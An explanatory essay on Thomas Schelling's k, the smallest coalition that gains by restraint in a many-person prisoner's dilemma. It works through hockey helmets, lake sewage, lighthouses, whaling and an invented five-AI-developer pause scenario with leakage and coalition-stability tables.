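# Schelling's k: the smallest coalition that gains by restraint when everyone else abstains

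## Choices whose payoff depends on how many others make them

Some precautions leave the person who takes them worse off and mostly benefit other people. A fishing crew that respects a catch limit leaves more fish for every boat, including the boats that ignore the limit, and if it is the only crew to do so, it goes home with less. But if enough crews hold back, they may end up better off than when nobody did, even if the rest keep fishing as much as they can. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group that gains by holding back while everyone else carries on. The question of how many participants are enough also arises for states weighing a treaty and companies deciding whether to pause work on a risky technology.

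### The hockey helmets

Schelling's first example is hockey helmets. In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury from an opponent's stick, and *Newsweek* reported on why professional players still went without helmets. Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, all the players would wear them and nobody would mind. Don Awrey, shaken by the sight of Green, said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Awrey did not wear one.

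According to a 2005 retelling in a Taipei Times column, hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote by secret ballot. Schelling's article mentions no ballot and cites only what a few players told a magazine. Those remarks are weak evidence about hockey, but they are enough to raise the question of how people can all want a rule and yet all decline to do voluntarily what it would require.

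Schelling classed the puzzle among "binary choices with externalities". A binary choice is an either-or decision, such as whether to wear a helmet or sign a treaty. Negotiators can argue over many details of a treaty, but once they have a final draft, each government usually has only to decide whether to sign. An externality is present when one person's choice matters to someone else. You may care what I do even though it doesn't change what you do (you will drive whether or not I drive, but you would like me off the road). Or you may not mind which choice I make but need to know it to make your own, as when we meet on a path and must each pass on one side. Often both are true. A hockey player without a helmet has, or believes he has, a slight edge over an opponent who wears one, and he also helps to keep helmets looking timid.

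Here, *restraint* means the choice that helps the others but leaves the chooser worse off, and *racing* means carrying on without restraint. Schelling called these choices Right and Left, after the directions on a diagram. The neutral labels matter because restraint helps the other members of a group, whom outsiders may not wish well. His examples of groups with this problem include racketeers enforcing a code of silence and conspirators organising a monopoly.

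### Two players

The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked out in 1950 and which is named after an illustration by Albert Tucker. In this two-player example, a player who shows restraint loses 2 points and gives the other player 3. (The numbers are invented, and any others with the same ordering would do.) In each cell, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

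| | The other shows restraint | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **You show restraint** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the other player holds back, you get 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. If the other races, you get 0 by racing and −2 by holding back. Racing is better for you either way, which makes it your *dominant choice*. Each player also prefers that the other hold back, whatever they do themselves. Schelling's last requirement is that you gain more from the other's restraint (3) than you lose by your own (2), so that both players do better by holding back together (1 each) than by racing together (0 each).

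Both players nevertheless race, and once they do, neither can gain by switching alone, which makes the outcome an *equilibrium*. It is inefficient because both players would prefer the top left cell, and Schelling thought the game was fascinating only because of this inefficiency. Players who reach the bottom right cell have made no mistake, so explaining the arithmetic to them will not change their choices. They need a way to tie those choices together, such as a contract that a court will enforce.

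David Hume observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand people could not, since each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Such a person is a *free rider*, someone who benefits from others' restraint without exercising any himself. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds that when nobody contributes, there is a free rider problem but no free riding, because there are no contributions to benefit from, as in a league where no player wears a helmet.

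### When "the other" becomes "the others"

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, you face one other player, who either shows restraint or races. With three players, one of the others may show restraint while the other races. The two-player definition doesn't determine whether you would still prefer to race in that case, or whether you would be better off than if both others had raced. Extending the prisoner's dilemma to more players therefore requires specifying the payoffs in these mixed cases.

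In a group of ten actors, each faces nine others, who can divide themselves between restraint and racing in 512 ways. Schelling simplified this by assuming that every actor is in the same position and that only the number of others showing restraint matters, not which ones. Each actor then faces ten possible situations, from none of the nine showing restraint to all nine. This drastic assumption poorly describes any group in which one member is far larger than the rest, though Schelling pointed out that an actor who both affects others and feels their effects twice as strongly can count as two.

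He then had two questions to settle. Is an actor always better off the more of the others hold back? And does the actor prefer to race no matter how many of them do? Schelling answered yes to both, "tentatively", for the sake of having a definition. His multi-person prisoner's dilemma has four conditions:

1. There are n actors, each with the same either-or choice and the same payoffs.
2. Each has a dominant choice, and it is the same one for everybody. Here that choice is racing.
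3. Whichever way an actor chooses, it is better off the more of the others show restraint.
4. There is some number k, greater than 1, such that if k or more actors show restraint and the rest race, those showing restraint are better off than if everyone had raced. If fewer than k do so, they are not.

Suppose ten actors can each race or hold back. An actor who holds back loses 5 points and gives every other actor 2. If everyone races, everyone gets 0. If three hold back, each receives 4 points from the other two and loses 5, finishing at −1. If four hold back, each receives 6 and loses 5, finishing at 1. So k, the smallest coalition that gains by restraint, is 4. The six who race get 8 points each and lose none. If all ten held back, each would finish at 13.

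The "greater than 1" in the fourth condition follows from the second, because an actor that holds back alone does worse than if it had raced with everyone else. The third condition allows k to be a single threshold, because members' payoff can only rise as a coalition grows, so if four members gain, five will too. The Stanford entry defines the many-person dilemma more loosely. It still has racing dominate and everyone prefer universal restraint to none, and it fixes the best and worst outcomes, but it does not require that each additional cooperator help. Under that definition, a coalition of four might gain while a coalition of five did not, in which case there would be no single threshold.

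The hockey players may not meet the second condition. If a player goes without a helmet because wearing one makes him less effective, he has that reason however many others wear one, and a helmet rule will always need enforcing. If he goes without because he fears ridicule, the reason weakens as helmets become common, and a player who doesn't wear one "because the other guys don't" might willingly do so once they did. Schelling made the same distinction. In some situations people keep to the better arrangement without enforcement once they reach it, while in others, including the multi-person prisoner's dilemma, they need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. He found a k in both kinds of situation, and came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was not very special when many people were involved.

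A helmet rule can also change the payoffs just by existing. Schelling remarked that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet when the league requires it. He then set the point aside and assumed for the rest of the article that payoffs depend only on what people choose, not on how they come to choose it.

### What "viable" means

Schelling described k as the minimum size of a *viable* coalition. He meant only that, if nobody else cooperates, the members are better off than they would be if everyone raced. Readers can easily mistake "viable" for a claim that the coalition will survive.

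In the ten-actor example, a coalition of four is viable because each member gets 1 instead of 0. But each member would do even better by leaving. A member who quits while the other three continue no longer loses 5 points through its own restraint and still gets 6 from theirs, so its payoff rises from 1 to 6. A member gains by leaving a coalition of any size, because racing is the dominant choice. Schelling made this point when he introduced k, writing that membership can be profitable for those who join, "though more profitable for those who stay out". The value of k does not depend on whether anything would keep the members in the coalition or on how they came together. Schelling used "coalition" to mean simply the people who end up choosing restraint, whether through a contract, under someone's coercion, or because they live by the golden rule.

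At the other extreme, k may equal n. Then a coalition gains by restraint only if it includes everyone, and a single holdout makes all the others lose by their restraint.

The comparison with universal racing also leaves out how people feel about being taken advantage of. The Stanford entry describes a "sucker effect", a reluctance to contribute when others free-ride, which can operate even when contributing would benefit the contributor. In the example above, four of the ten actors would get 1 point each while the other six got 8 each. The four would be materially better off than under universal racing, but a real group might well refuse, so k should probably be treated as a lower bound when predicting behaviour.

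### Where the idea went

Schelling circulated the article as a Harvard discussion paper in 1972, a year before the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it. Most readers met the argument later, in his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), and often under a different title. An interviewer for the Richmond Fed, for example, called it "Hockey Helmets, Daylight Saving, and Other Binary Choices". When Schelling shared the Nobel prize in economics with Robert Aumann in 2005, the committee cited an earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The Taipei Times columnist thought *Micromotives* would eventually be seen as the more important book.

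The political theorist Russell Hardin also used the letter k, in nearly the same sense, in *Collective Action* (1982). Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of anonymous graduate-student notes that should be treated with caution, quotes him as defining k as the size of any subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good" without help from the other members. Hardin was arguing with Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) had led social scientists to expect small groups to organise and large ones to fail. According to the notes, Hardin replied that Olson had conflated k with n, the size of the whole group, and that a group's prospects depend on k and have no necessary connection with n. On that view, a group of a thousand in which one member would gain by providing the good alone is better placed than a group of five that needs all five.

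Hardin's k can therefore equal 1, unlike Schelling's. A group with a k of 1 is what Olson called "privileged", meaning that it contains somebody who gains by acting alone. Racing is no longer dominant for that actor, so by Schelling's definition the group is no longer in a multi-person prisoner's dilemma. The difference between the two definitions matters whenever one participant is much bigger than the others.

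Hardin returned to the subject when he wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. He argued that a subgroup of k members, perhaps a small fraction of the whole, might gain even if it bore the entire cost, but its members would then face their own collective action problem, made worse by seeing everyone else benefit without contributing. He also explained why withdrawing cooperation is a weaker remedy in larger groups. In a trade between two people, if one tries to take without giving, the other calls off the deal. When n − k people ride free on the efforts of k, the k cannot punish them by stopping work without giving up their own gains.

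Writers on international relations later borrowed the letter for the term "k-group", meaning a small group of states able to provide a common good for itself. They were debating hegemonic stability theory, which explains cooperation among states by the leadership of a single dominant state and which Snidal (1985) criticized in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. In Hardin's terms, a dominant state that gains from providing the good by itself is a k of 1. When no state is large enough to do this, a k-group might provide the good instead.

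## Drawing the payoff curves and finding k

To find k, you first identify the group, the two choices, and the *baseline*, which is the payoff each actor gets if everyone races. You then calculate the payoffs from restraint and from racing for each possible number of restrained actors, and plot them as two curves. The restraint curve starts below the baseline because an actor loses by holding back alone. k is the number of restrained actors at which that curve first rises above the baseline.

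### Five villages on a lake

A teaching exercise, *Shapley-Shubik game. Solution*, has numbers small enough to do by hand. Five villages draw their drinking water from a lake and discharge their sewage into it. A village can treat its sewage for 50,000 a year. Each village also pays to make the lake water drinkable, and that bill comes to 20,000 a year for every village that discharges untreated sewage. In thousands, a village's total costs are:

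| Other villages that treat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Your cost if you treat** | 130 | 110 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| **Your cost if you don't** | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

If no village treats its sewage, each pays 100. (These are costs, so lower is better, and the curves would be the other way up on a diagram of payoffs.) A village that treats its sewage pays 130 if it acts alone, 110 if one other village joins it, and 90 if two others do. The smallest coalition that gains therefore has three members, because 90 is the first of these costs below 100. Not treating is dominant because it is 30 cheaper however many others treat theirs, and the two villages outside a coalition of three pay only 40 each.

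You could easily read k as 2 here instead of 3, because the exercise uses the letter k for the number of *other* villages that treat their sewage, and the coalition starts to gain in the column headed 2. The same mistake is easy to make with Schelling's article. He defined k as the size of a coalition, but drew the curves for a population of n + 1, so that n would be the number of others each person faces, and then marked k on that axis. A difference of one doesn't matter among a million drivers, but among five villages it decides whether the coalition saves money. Carling (1987) argued more broadly in *The Schelling Diagram* that *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* leaves the diagram ambiguous between two types that look alike but mean different things, and that people who confuse them are liable to misread the situation.

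One way around the problem is to count everybody on the horizontal axis. The restraint curve then runs from 1 to n, since somebody must be showing restraint for it to have a payoff, and the racing curve runs from 0 to n − 1. You can read k directly off this graph, but the vertical gap between the curves doesn't equal what an actor gains by switching, because switching also changes the total by one. If the axis counts only the others, the gap does equal that gain, but you can't read k directly. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) count only the others in *OpenSocialJax*, a set of test games for AI agents, where they compare the returns from cooperating and from defecting when the same number of co-players cooperate.

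To find k, you need the height of the curves as well as the gap between them. Kaminski (2015), in *Schelling Games, Kuran Dominos and Electoral Coalitions*, pointed out that the difference between the two payoffs is enough to find the equilibria, unless you care about absolute payoffs. In the lake exercise the difference is 30 whatever the others do. Suppose instead that treating sewage cost 40 and each untreated discharge added 10 to everyone's bill. The difference would still be 30 in every column, but the baseline would fall to 50, and a village that treated its sewage would pay less than 50 only if all five did, so k would be 5. You can safely subtract the same number from every payoff, as the examples below do to put the baseline at zero, but if you subtract the racing curve from both curves to flatten it, you can no longer find k.

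Real cases seldom come with a table of payoffs. For games between learning programs, researchers can run the game many times and measure the curves. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) does this by treating each agent's whole way of playing as a single choice between restraint and no restraint. Researchers still have to decide which ways of playing count as restraint, and the paper's appendix shows diagrams for several possible classifications.

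### The straight-line case

If each additional act of restraint is worth the same as the last, both curves are straight lines and k has a formula. Schelling set it out in a footnote. Put the baseline at zero, and let the unit of measurement be the loss to someone who shows restraint alone. Let X be the share of the population showing restraint. Then

racing pays aX, and restraint pays bX − 1.

Here a is what a racer gains when everyone else holds back, and b is what someone who also holds back gains, before subtracting the cost of restraint. The restraint line reaches zero when bX = 1, so k, as a share of the population, is 1/b. If b is 4, a coalition of a quarter of the population breaks even, and any larger coalition gains. If b is 1.25, the coalition needs 80% of the population to break even. If b is less than 1, even universal restraint gains less than it costs, so there is no k.

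The formula doesn't contain a, so k doesn't depend on how much the free riders gain, though their gain does affect the total.

In a small group, one actor is a noticeable share of the whole and a coalition can't have half a member, so the formula needs some care. Bischi and Merlone (2010), in *Binary choices in small and large groups*, use fractions of the population for large groups and whole numbers for small ones. With whole numbers, suppose an actor who holds back alone loses c, and each member's restraint is worth e to every other member. A member of a coalition of m then gains (m − 1)e and loses c, so k is the smallest whole number greater than 1 + c/e.

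In the earlier group of ten, an actor lost 5 by holding back and gave each of the others 2. A coalition's members therefore break even at a size of 1 + 5/2, or 3.5, so k is 4. In the lake exercise, a village that treats its sewage alone spends 50 and saves 20 on its own drinking water, for a net loss of 30, and it saves each of the others 20. The break-even size is 1 + 30/20, or 2.5, so k is 3.

### Five AI developers

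The next example uses invented numbers, and its payoff curves bend. Five companies are developing a powerful AI system, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe would lower every developer's payoff by 1, whoever caused it. A developer can pause, which removes its own 10% risk but lowers its payoff by 0.15.

If all five race, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.59, so the risk is 0.41. This is less than the 0.50 given by adding five lots of 10%, because that sum double-counts cases in which two or more developers would each have caused the catastrophe. With four racing, the risk is 0.344, and it keeps falling as fewer race. The last two columns show how much better or worse off each developer is than if all five raced.

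| Number pausing | Risk | Fall in risk | Each developer that pauses | Each developer that races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.066 | −0.084 | +0.066 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.139 | −0.011 | +0.139 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.220 | +0.070 | +0.220 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.310 | +0.160 | +0.310 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.410 | +0.260 | n/a |

A coalition gains when risk falls by more than 0.15. Two developers fall just short of this reduction, but three are enough, so k is 3.

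Racing is nevertheless dominant. A developer that pauses lowers the risk by 0.066 if the other four race, and by 0.100 if they have all paused, which is the most any single pause can achieve. Both reductions are smaller than the 0.15 the developer loses by pausing. A pause lowers the risk by less when many others are still racing because one of them may well cause a catastrophe anyway.

The answer is less solid than a whole number makes it look. Two developers fall short by only 0.011. If pausing cost 0.13 instead of 0.15, k would be 2, and if it cost 0.25, k would be 4. At 0.35 it would take all five, and above 0.41 no coalition would gain. With a guess at the cost that could be wrong by half in either direction, the honest answer would be "somewhere between two and four". (At the very bottom of that range racing would also stop being dominant, since the last developer still racing would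 prefer to pause.)

The fixed cost is a strong assumption. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to four rivals, while one that pauses with three others can lose them to only one. If so, the cost is highest for the smallest coalitions, and the restraint curve starts lower and climbs more steeply than the table shows. You would then find k by comparing the fall in risk for each coalition size with the cost of pausing at that size.

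Now suppose there are ten such developers instead of five. If all ten race, the risk is 0.65. If three pause, it falls by 0.130, which is not enough, but if four pause, it falls by 0.183, which is. So k rises from 3 to 4, but falls as a share of the group from 60% to 40%.

A different assumption about the harm changes the answer much more. Suppose one developer is enough to cause the full harm, so the risk stays at 0.41 as long as anyone is racing. The first four pauses then achieve nothing, and the fifth removes the whole risk. So k equals n, and n has to include everyone capable of causing the harm, whether or not they have shown interest in an agreement. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, takes an example from Russell Hardin of a good that depends on everyone's restraint: quiet on a suburban Sunday morning, which one noisy neighbour can spoil for the whole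 street.

Needing all five developers has the advantage that racing is no longer dominant. Once the other four have paused, the fifth faces a risk of 0.41 if it races and a cost of 0.15 if it pauses, so it prefers to pause too. But before pausing, each of the others must be confident that nobody will hold out.

### How k changes with the size of the group

Going from five developers to ten raised k by one. In other situations k would have doubled or stayed the same. Schelling counted the relationship between k and n as the second important characteristic of the problem, after k itself. Depending on the case, the number that matters may be k, the share k/n, or the number outside the coalition, n − k.

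Schelling's example of a fixed k is a lighthouse, though the figures here are invented. If a light costs 100 a year and is worth 11 to each shipowner who uses the harbour, ten owners can pay 10 each and come out ahead. Nine can't, because they would each have to pay a little over 11. The ten gain the same amount whether five other ships use the light for free or five hundred do. If more traffic means more danger of collision, the light becomes worth more to each owner as n grows, and k may fall.

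The lighthouse works this way because one ship's use of the light leaves just as much for the next. Hovi, following Mancur Olson, called such goods *inclusive* and contrasted them with *exclusive* goods, where what one person consumes is lost to the others. His example of an exclusive good is a pie that everyone in the group is entitled to share. Suppose the pie costs 100 to bake, is worth 200, and is divided equally among all n people, so that each slice is worth 200/n. If k people split the cost, each pays 100/k, and they gain only if k is more than half of n. The coalition must therefore be a fixed proportion of the group, and doubling the group roughly doubles the number of people needed.

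In whaling, by contrast, everyone else can still catch the whales that restrained crews leave alone. Schelling pointed out that if enough people hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers can make themselves better off. Whether a coalition gains therefore depends on how many crews stay outside it. If the stock can survive at most ten unrestrained crews, a fleet of 30 needs a coalition of 20, and a fleet of 100 needs one of 90.

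k can even grow faster than the group. Schelling imagined a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels operate at once, and a scheme whose participants each operate only a third of the time. With 100 shipowners, 90 participants put 30 vessels in the harbour at a time and the ten outsiders add theirs, for a total of 40. With 120 shipowners, all 120 have to take part to keep the number down to 40. Twenty more owners have raised k by 30. The reason is that each newcomer who stays out adds a whole vessel, while each new participant removes only two-thirds of one, so it takes one and a half new participants to offset one newcomer. With 121 owners, even universal participation leaves the harbour slightly too full.

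Guo and colleagues tested both a public good that contributors provide and a stock that outsiders can use up. In one game, agents can eat apples only if somebody keeps a shared river clean. In the other, apples grow back only while enough of them remain on the trees. In teams of five that mixed different language models, a single cooperative agent was able to keep the river clean, although doing so reduced its own return. It could not stop the others from stripping the trees. These results don't give a value of k for either game, since a lone cleaner that keeps the river clean may still do worse than if nobody had cleaned. But they do show how much more one agent can achieve when its contribution stays in place than when the others can consume whatever it leaves.

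The invented AI developers are closer to the lighthouse example when the group is small and closer to the whalers when it is large. With 20 developers, k is 8 and 12 can stay outside. With 50, k is 33, and with 100 it is 82. However large the group, no more than 18 can stay outside, because 19 racers would still create a risk above 0.86, and reducing the risk from near certainty to that level isn't worth giving up 0.15. So k for a much larger group can't be found by scaling up the k for five developers.

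The size of the group may also depend on what the coalition does. Schelling noted that if some people fish without limit and others follow rules, the number who fish at all may depend on the yields inside and outside the scheme. His extreme case is a turnpike with an endless supply of cars waiting to use it. However many drivers cut back, new ones take their place, and congestion stays the same.

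### Leakage

Even without newcomers, outsiders may respond to the coalition's restraint by increasing their harmful activity. Other boats may fish harder when some crews hold back, or other companies may speed up when a rival pauses. This increase is called *leakage*. The developers' table doesn't yet include leakage, because it keeps each racer's risk at 10% whatever the others do.

Suppose that as soon as anyone pauses, the developers still racing speed up to take advantage, and each one's chance of causing a catastrophe rises to 15%.

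| Number pausing | Risk without leakage | Risk with leakage | Each that pauses, with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.410 | n/a |
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.478 | −0.218 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.386 | −0.126 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.278 | −0.018 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.150 | +0.110 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | +0.260 |

k is now 4. But the first row with a pause in it is more worrying than the change in k. A developer that pauses alone raises the total risk from 0.410 to 0.478, which leaves all five worse off, including the four that raced. A pair does reduce the risk, but only by 0.024, and each of the two pays 0.15 for it. A developer might be willing to pause at its own expense for the sake of everyone else, and without leakage that would be a real, if costly, contribution. With this much leakage, a lone pause defeats its own purpose.

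Leakage on this scale also breaks Schelling's condition that each actor is better off the more of the others show restraint, because the racing curve falls before it rises. You can still find k by comparing each point with the baseline, but you can no longer assume that the benefits begin with the first member and grow with each new one. With four pausing, the last racer is indifferent between racing and pausing, since it faces a risk of 0.15 and could remove it by giving up 0.15.

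The answer changes before the outsiders' risk reaches 15%, because a coalition of three gains only while each of the two developers outside it stays below a risk of about 14%. Defending a k of 3 would require showing that a pause by three companies would raise the risk from each of the other two by less than 4 percentage points, which is a claim about the outsiders' behavior rather than the technology.

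### When the best total lies below k

Besides comparing one member's payoff with the baseline, you can add up the payoffs of the whole group, racers included, and find how much restraint makes the total largest. Schelling drew the group's payoff as a dotted line between the two curves. The total is meaningful only if the payoffs have a common measure, such as money or lives. His example of payoffs without one is people's reactions to a bad smell. Finding k doesn't require a common measure, because each member compares its own payoff with its own baseline.

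For the five developers, the total is greatest when all five pause, but in other cases it peaks before everyone takes part. Schelling thought it was probably best to vaccinate less than the whole population against smallpox, because each vaccination carries a small risk and the benefits to others taper off before everyone is vaccinated. He cited a 1972 magazine report that the United States had had no confirmed case since 1949, while complications from the vaccine were killing six to eight Americans a year. If the best figure is 90%, someone has to decide which 10% of people go unvaccinated.

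The more awkward possibility is that the best total lies below k. Then the group as a whole does best with so little restraint that those who show it are worse off than if everyone had raced. The straight-line case shows when this happens. A share X of the group gets bX − 1 each, and the rest get aX each, so the average payoff is

X(bX − 1) + (1 − X)aX = (a − 1)X − (a − b)X².

If a is greater than b, this expression rises to a peak and then falls, and the peak is at X = (a − 1) / 2(a − b), unless that is more than 1, in which case universal restraint is best. The members break even at X = 1/b. The peak comes before that point if b(a − 1) is less than 2(a − b), and rearranging gives

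b < 2a/(a + 1).

With a = 3 and b = 1.2, b is below the bound of 1.5. The average payoff peaks when 56% show restraint, but restraint doesn't break even until 83% do. At the peak, each person showing restraint loses a third of a unit and each racer gains 1.67, for an average gain of 0.56. If everyone showed restraint, each would gain only 0.2.

In a scanned copy of Schelling's article, a footnote gives the bound as 2a/(a + 3) and adds that a must be greater than 3 for the case to arise. These statements are consistent with each other, so a single misread character probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. But the example above can be checked by hand, and it has a equal to 3, which the footnote rules out. The footnote's other bound is correct. Universal restraint gives the largest total when b is at least (a + 1)/2, which is 2 in this example.

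The pattern arises when racers benefit much more from other people's restraint than the restrained do. A limit on whaling might be so strict that the crews who obey it catch little even when whales are plentiful, while a few crews who ignore it do very well. Schelling observed that if nobody can compensate the people who hold back, any viable coalition has to be inefficiently large. To avoid this, the group could take turns holding back, draw lots, or have the racers pay the restrained out of the larger total.

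Sometimes it is better to change the rule. Schelling thought it would be silly to limit each hunter to one deer a season if the rangers then had to shoot the surplus. A more generous limit would let everyone obey the law and still produce the best result, though he conceded that a fractional limit, such as one and a third deer per hunter, is hard to implement.

### Groups with no k

In some groups no coalition gains, whatever its size. The simplest reason is that members lose more by restraint than they could ever gain from it, as when b is less than 1 or when each of the five developers loses more than 0.41 by pausing. The group may also be too small. If the lighthouse needs ten owners to pay for it and the harbour has nine, no coalition there is viable, although a harbour with more owners and the same costs would have one.

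Less obviously, the restraint curve can slope down. Suppose drivers can choose between two highways. Anyone who moves from the first to the second relieves congestion on the first and adds to it on the second. If the second is a little worse even when empty, the drivers who take it help only those on the first, and a larger coalition of them makes the second slower. Schelling showed that it can still be wasteful for everybody to choose the first highway. Total travel time might fall if some drivers switched, but they would need compensation. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* reports the same opposed slopes among simulated agents that could "tag" a rival to remove it from play temporarily. When one more agent gave up tagging, the agents that still tagged did better and those that had already given it up did worse.

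If a payoff curve changes direction, finding k requires drawing the whole curve. Schelling imagined a population deciding whether to switch from counting in tens to counting in twelves. Either system works well if everyone uses it, but a half-and-half mixture is chaos. The payoff to switching may fall as the first people convert and recover only once most have done so. There is still a k, but it lies beyond the dip, and someone who looked only at the first few converts would conclude that no coalition could gain.

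At the other extreme, a group may need no coalition. Kaminski modelled vaccination with a vaccine that gives full protection at a fixed cost. When nobody else is vaccinated, the risk of infection is highest, so a single person gains by getting the vaccine. The restraint curve therefore starts above the baseline. The difficulty comes later, when so many people are vaccinated that the rest see no reason to do the same.

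### Mistakes in setting up the problem

A coalition gains by restraint if each member loses less than it would if everyone raced. When all five developers race, each loses 0.41. In a coalition of three, each member loses 0.34 from risk and cost together, so the coalition gains. Many wrong values of k come from comparing a member's loss with what it would lose by leaving, which is only 0.271 here. A member does better by leaving a coalition of any size in this example, as in the earlier one with ten actors, so that comparison can't identify a smallest coalition.

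The baseline also has to be universal racing rather than the current situation. If one of the five developers has already paused for its own reasons and will stay paused, the current risk is 0.344. Two more pauses would lower it by 0.154 to 0.19, so two of the remaining four could barely gain by acting together. This is useful to know, but k is the total number needed when nobody has paused yet. Schelling remarked in a footnote that with two unnamed choices, you can't say whether one helps other people or the other harms them until you pick a status quo.

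Miscounting the population does similar damage. Suppose an agreement's organisers recruit three of the five developers they know of, but there are really ten. The three lower the risk by 0.130 and each gives up 0.15, so each loses 0.02 instead of gaining the expected 0.07. Including organisations that couldn't cause the harm leads to errors in the other direction, because they add to the number of members without reducing the risk.

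Finally, the choice may not be binary. Companies can slow down without stopping, and crews can fish four days a week instead of three. Hovi warned that either-or models don't always lead to the same conclusions as models in which people choose how much to contribute. Schelling sketched a case in which people were stuck at a bad equilibrium until a third, intermediate option started them towards a much better one, even though nobody would stay with that option in the end.

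Even without such effects, milder restraint usually has its own k. Suppose the five developers could adopt a safeguard that halves a developer's risk, from 10% to 5%, and costs 0.05. Racing without it is still the dominant strategy. But if two developers adopt it together, they lower the overall risk by 0.067, so each gains 0.017 after the cost. That makes k 2, although the same two would lose by pausing. If all five adopted the safeguard, each would gain 0.133, about half of what each would gain if all five paused.

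## Testing whether the members would stay

In the five-developer example, each member of a coalition of three gains 0.07 compared with universal racing. If one member leaves and the other two keep pausing, the leaver gains 0.14. If the other two resume racing, the leaver gains 0 and would have done better to stay. So whether a coalition lasts depends on what the others would do if one member left.

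### Internal and external stability

Economists studying cartels had the same problem. A cartel raises prices by holding back output, and a firm outside it can sell as much as it likes at the higher price. Each member would therefore prefer to be outside the cartel, as long as the cartel continued. In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues published a two-part test for cartels. A *stable coalition* has both *internal stability*, which means no member would gain by leaving, and *external stability*, which means no outsider would gain by joining.

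Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied the test to pollution treaties in a 1993 paper that appears in FEEM's *Coalitions and Networks*, a collection from an Italian research foundation. They treated profit as a minimum requirement and stability as a separate one. Write P(m) for the payoff to each member of a coalition of m, and Q(m) for the payoff to each outsider, with universal racing at zero. Then a coalition of m is

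- profitable if P(m) is greater than 0,
- internally stable if P(m) is at least Q(m − 1), and
- externally stable if Q(m) is at least P(m + 1).

A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a coalition with one fewer member, so the second condition uses m − 1.

If the remaining members are sure to carry on, no coalition in a multi-person prisoner's dilemma can be internally stable, because racing is the dominant choice. The test becomes useful only once you say how they would react. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, pointed out that earlier pollution models had simply assumed a reaction. Carraro and Siniscalco kept the rest of the coalition together, while Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens had it break up into separate countries. For the five developers, the assumption decides the answer:

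| Size of coalition | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving if the rest keep pausing | Gain from leaving if the rest do what is now best for them as a group | Gain from leaving if the rest all resume racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.139 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.260 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0 |

If the remaining members always keep pausing, no coalition stays together. If they always resume racing, coalitions of all three sizes stay together. If they do what is best for them as a group, only the coalition of three, which is also the size k, stays together.

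### Why the stable size equals k

The match between the stable size and k extends beyond the example of the five developers. Suppose each actor first decides whether to join, and the members then decide together whether to show restraint. They will show restraint only if it leaves them better off than racing, which requires at least k members.

The straight-line case makes the argument exact. Let restraint cost c, and let each act of restraint give a benefit of b to every actor, including the one who shows it. Racing is dominant as long as b is less than c. Each member of a coalition of m gets mb − c, so k is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b. (This is the earlier formula for k, except that c there was the cost left after subtracting the actor's own share of the benefit. If c/b is itself a whole number, a coalition of that size only breaks even, and Schelling's strict definition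 requires one more member.)

In a coalition of exactly k, if one member left, the remaining k − 1 would lose by restraint and so would stop. The member who left would get nothing instead of kb − c, so each member stays. In any larger coalition, at least k members remain after one leaves, and they continue their restraint. The member who leaves saves the cost c, gives up only the benefit b of its own restraint, and gains c − b.

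A coalition of four developers is unstable because any one member would gain by leaving. Each member gets 0.160. If one leaves, the remaining three still gain 0.070 each by pausing, so they have no reason to stop pausing, and the leaver gets 0.220. A developer outside a coalition of three won't join it, because joining would lower its payoff from 0.220 to 0.160.

A group with fewer than k members would agree to race. A group of k − 1 isn't externally stable, because an outsider who joined would lead it to choose restraint and would gain as a result. In groups smaller than that, nobody gains by joining or leaving, but nobody shows restraint either.

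The result doesn't determine which three developers will join. Each of the two left outside gets more than three times as much as a member, so all five would prefer to let others form the coalition. They could all wait, and a coalition that would have been stable might never form.

### Small coalitions where most is at stake

If all n members of a group showed restraint, each would gain nb − c. Increasing b makes this gain larger but the stable coalition smaller. The next table shows this for n = 100 and c = 10.

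| Benefit of one act of restraint, b | Stable size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each would get if all 100 showed restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 390 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 50 |
| 0.11 | 91 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 1 |

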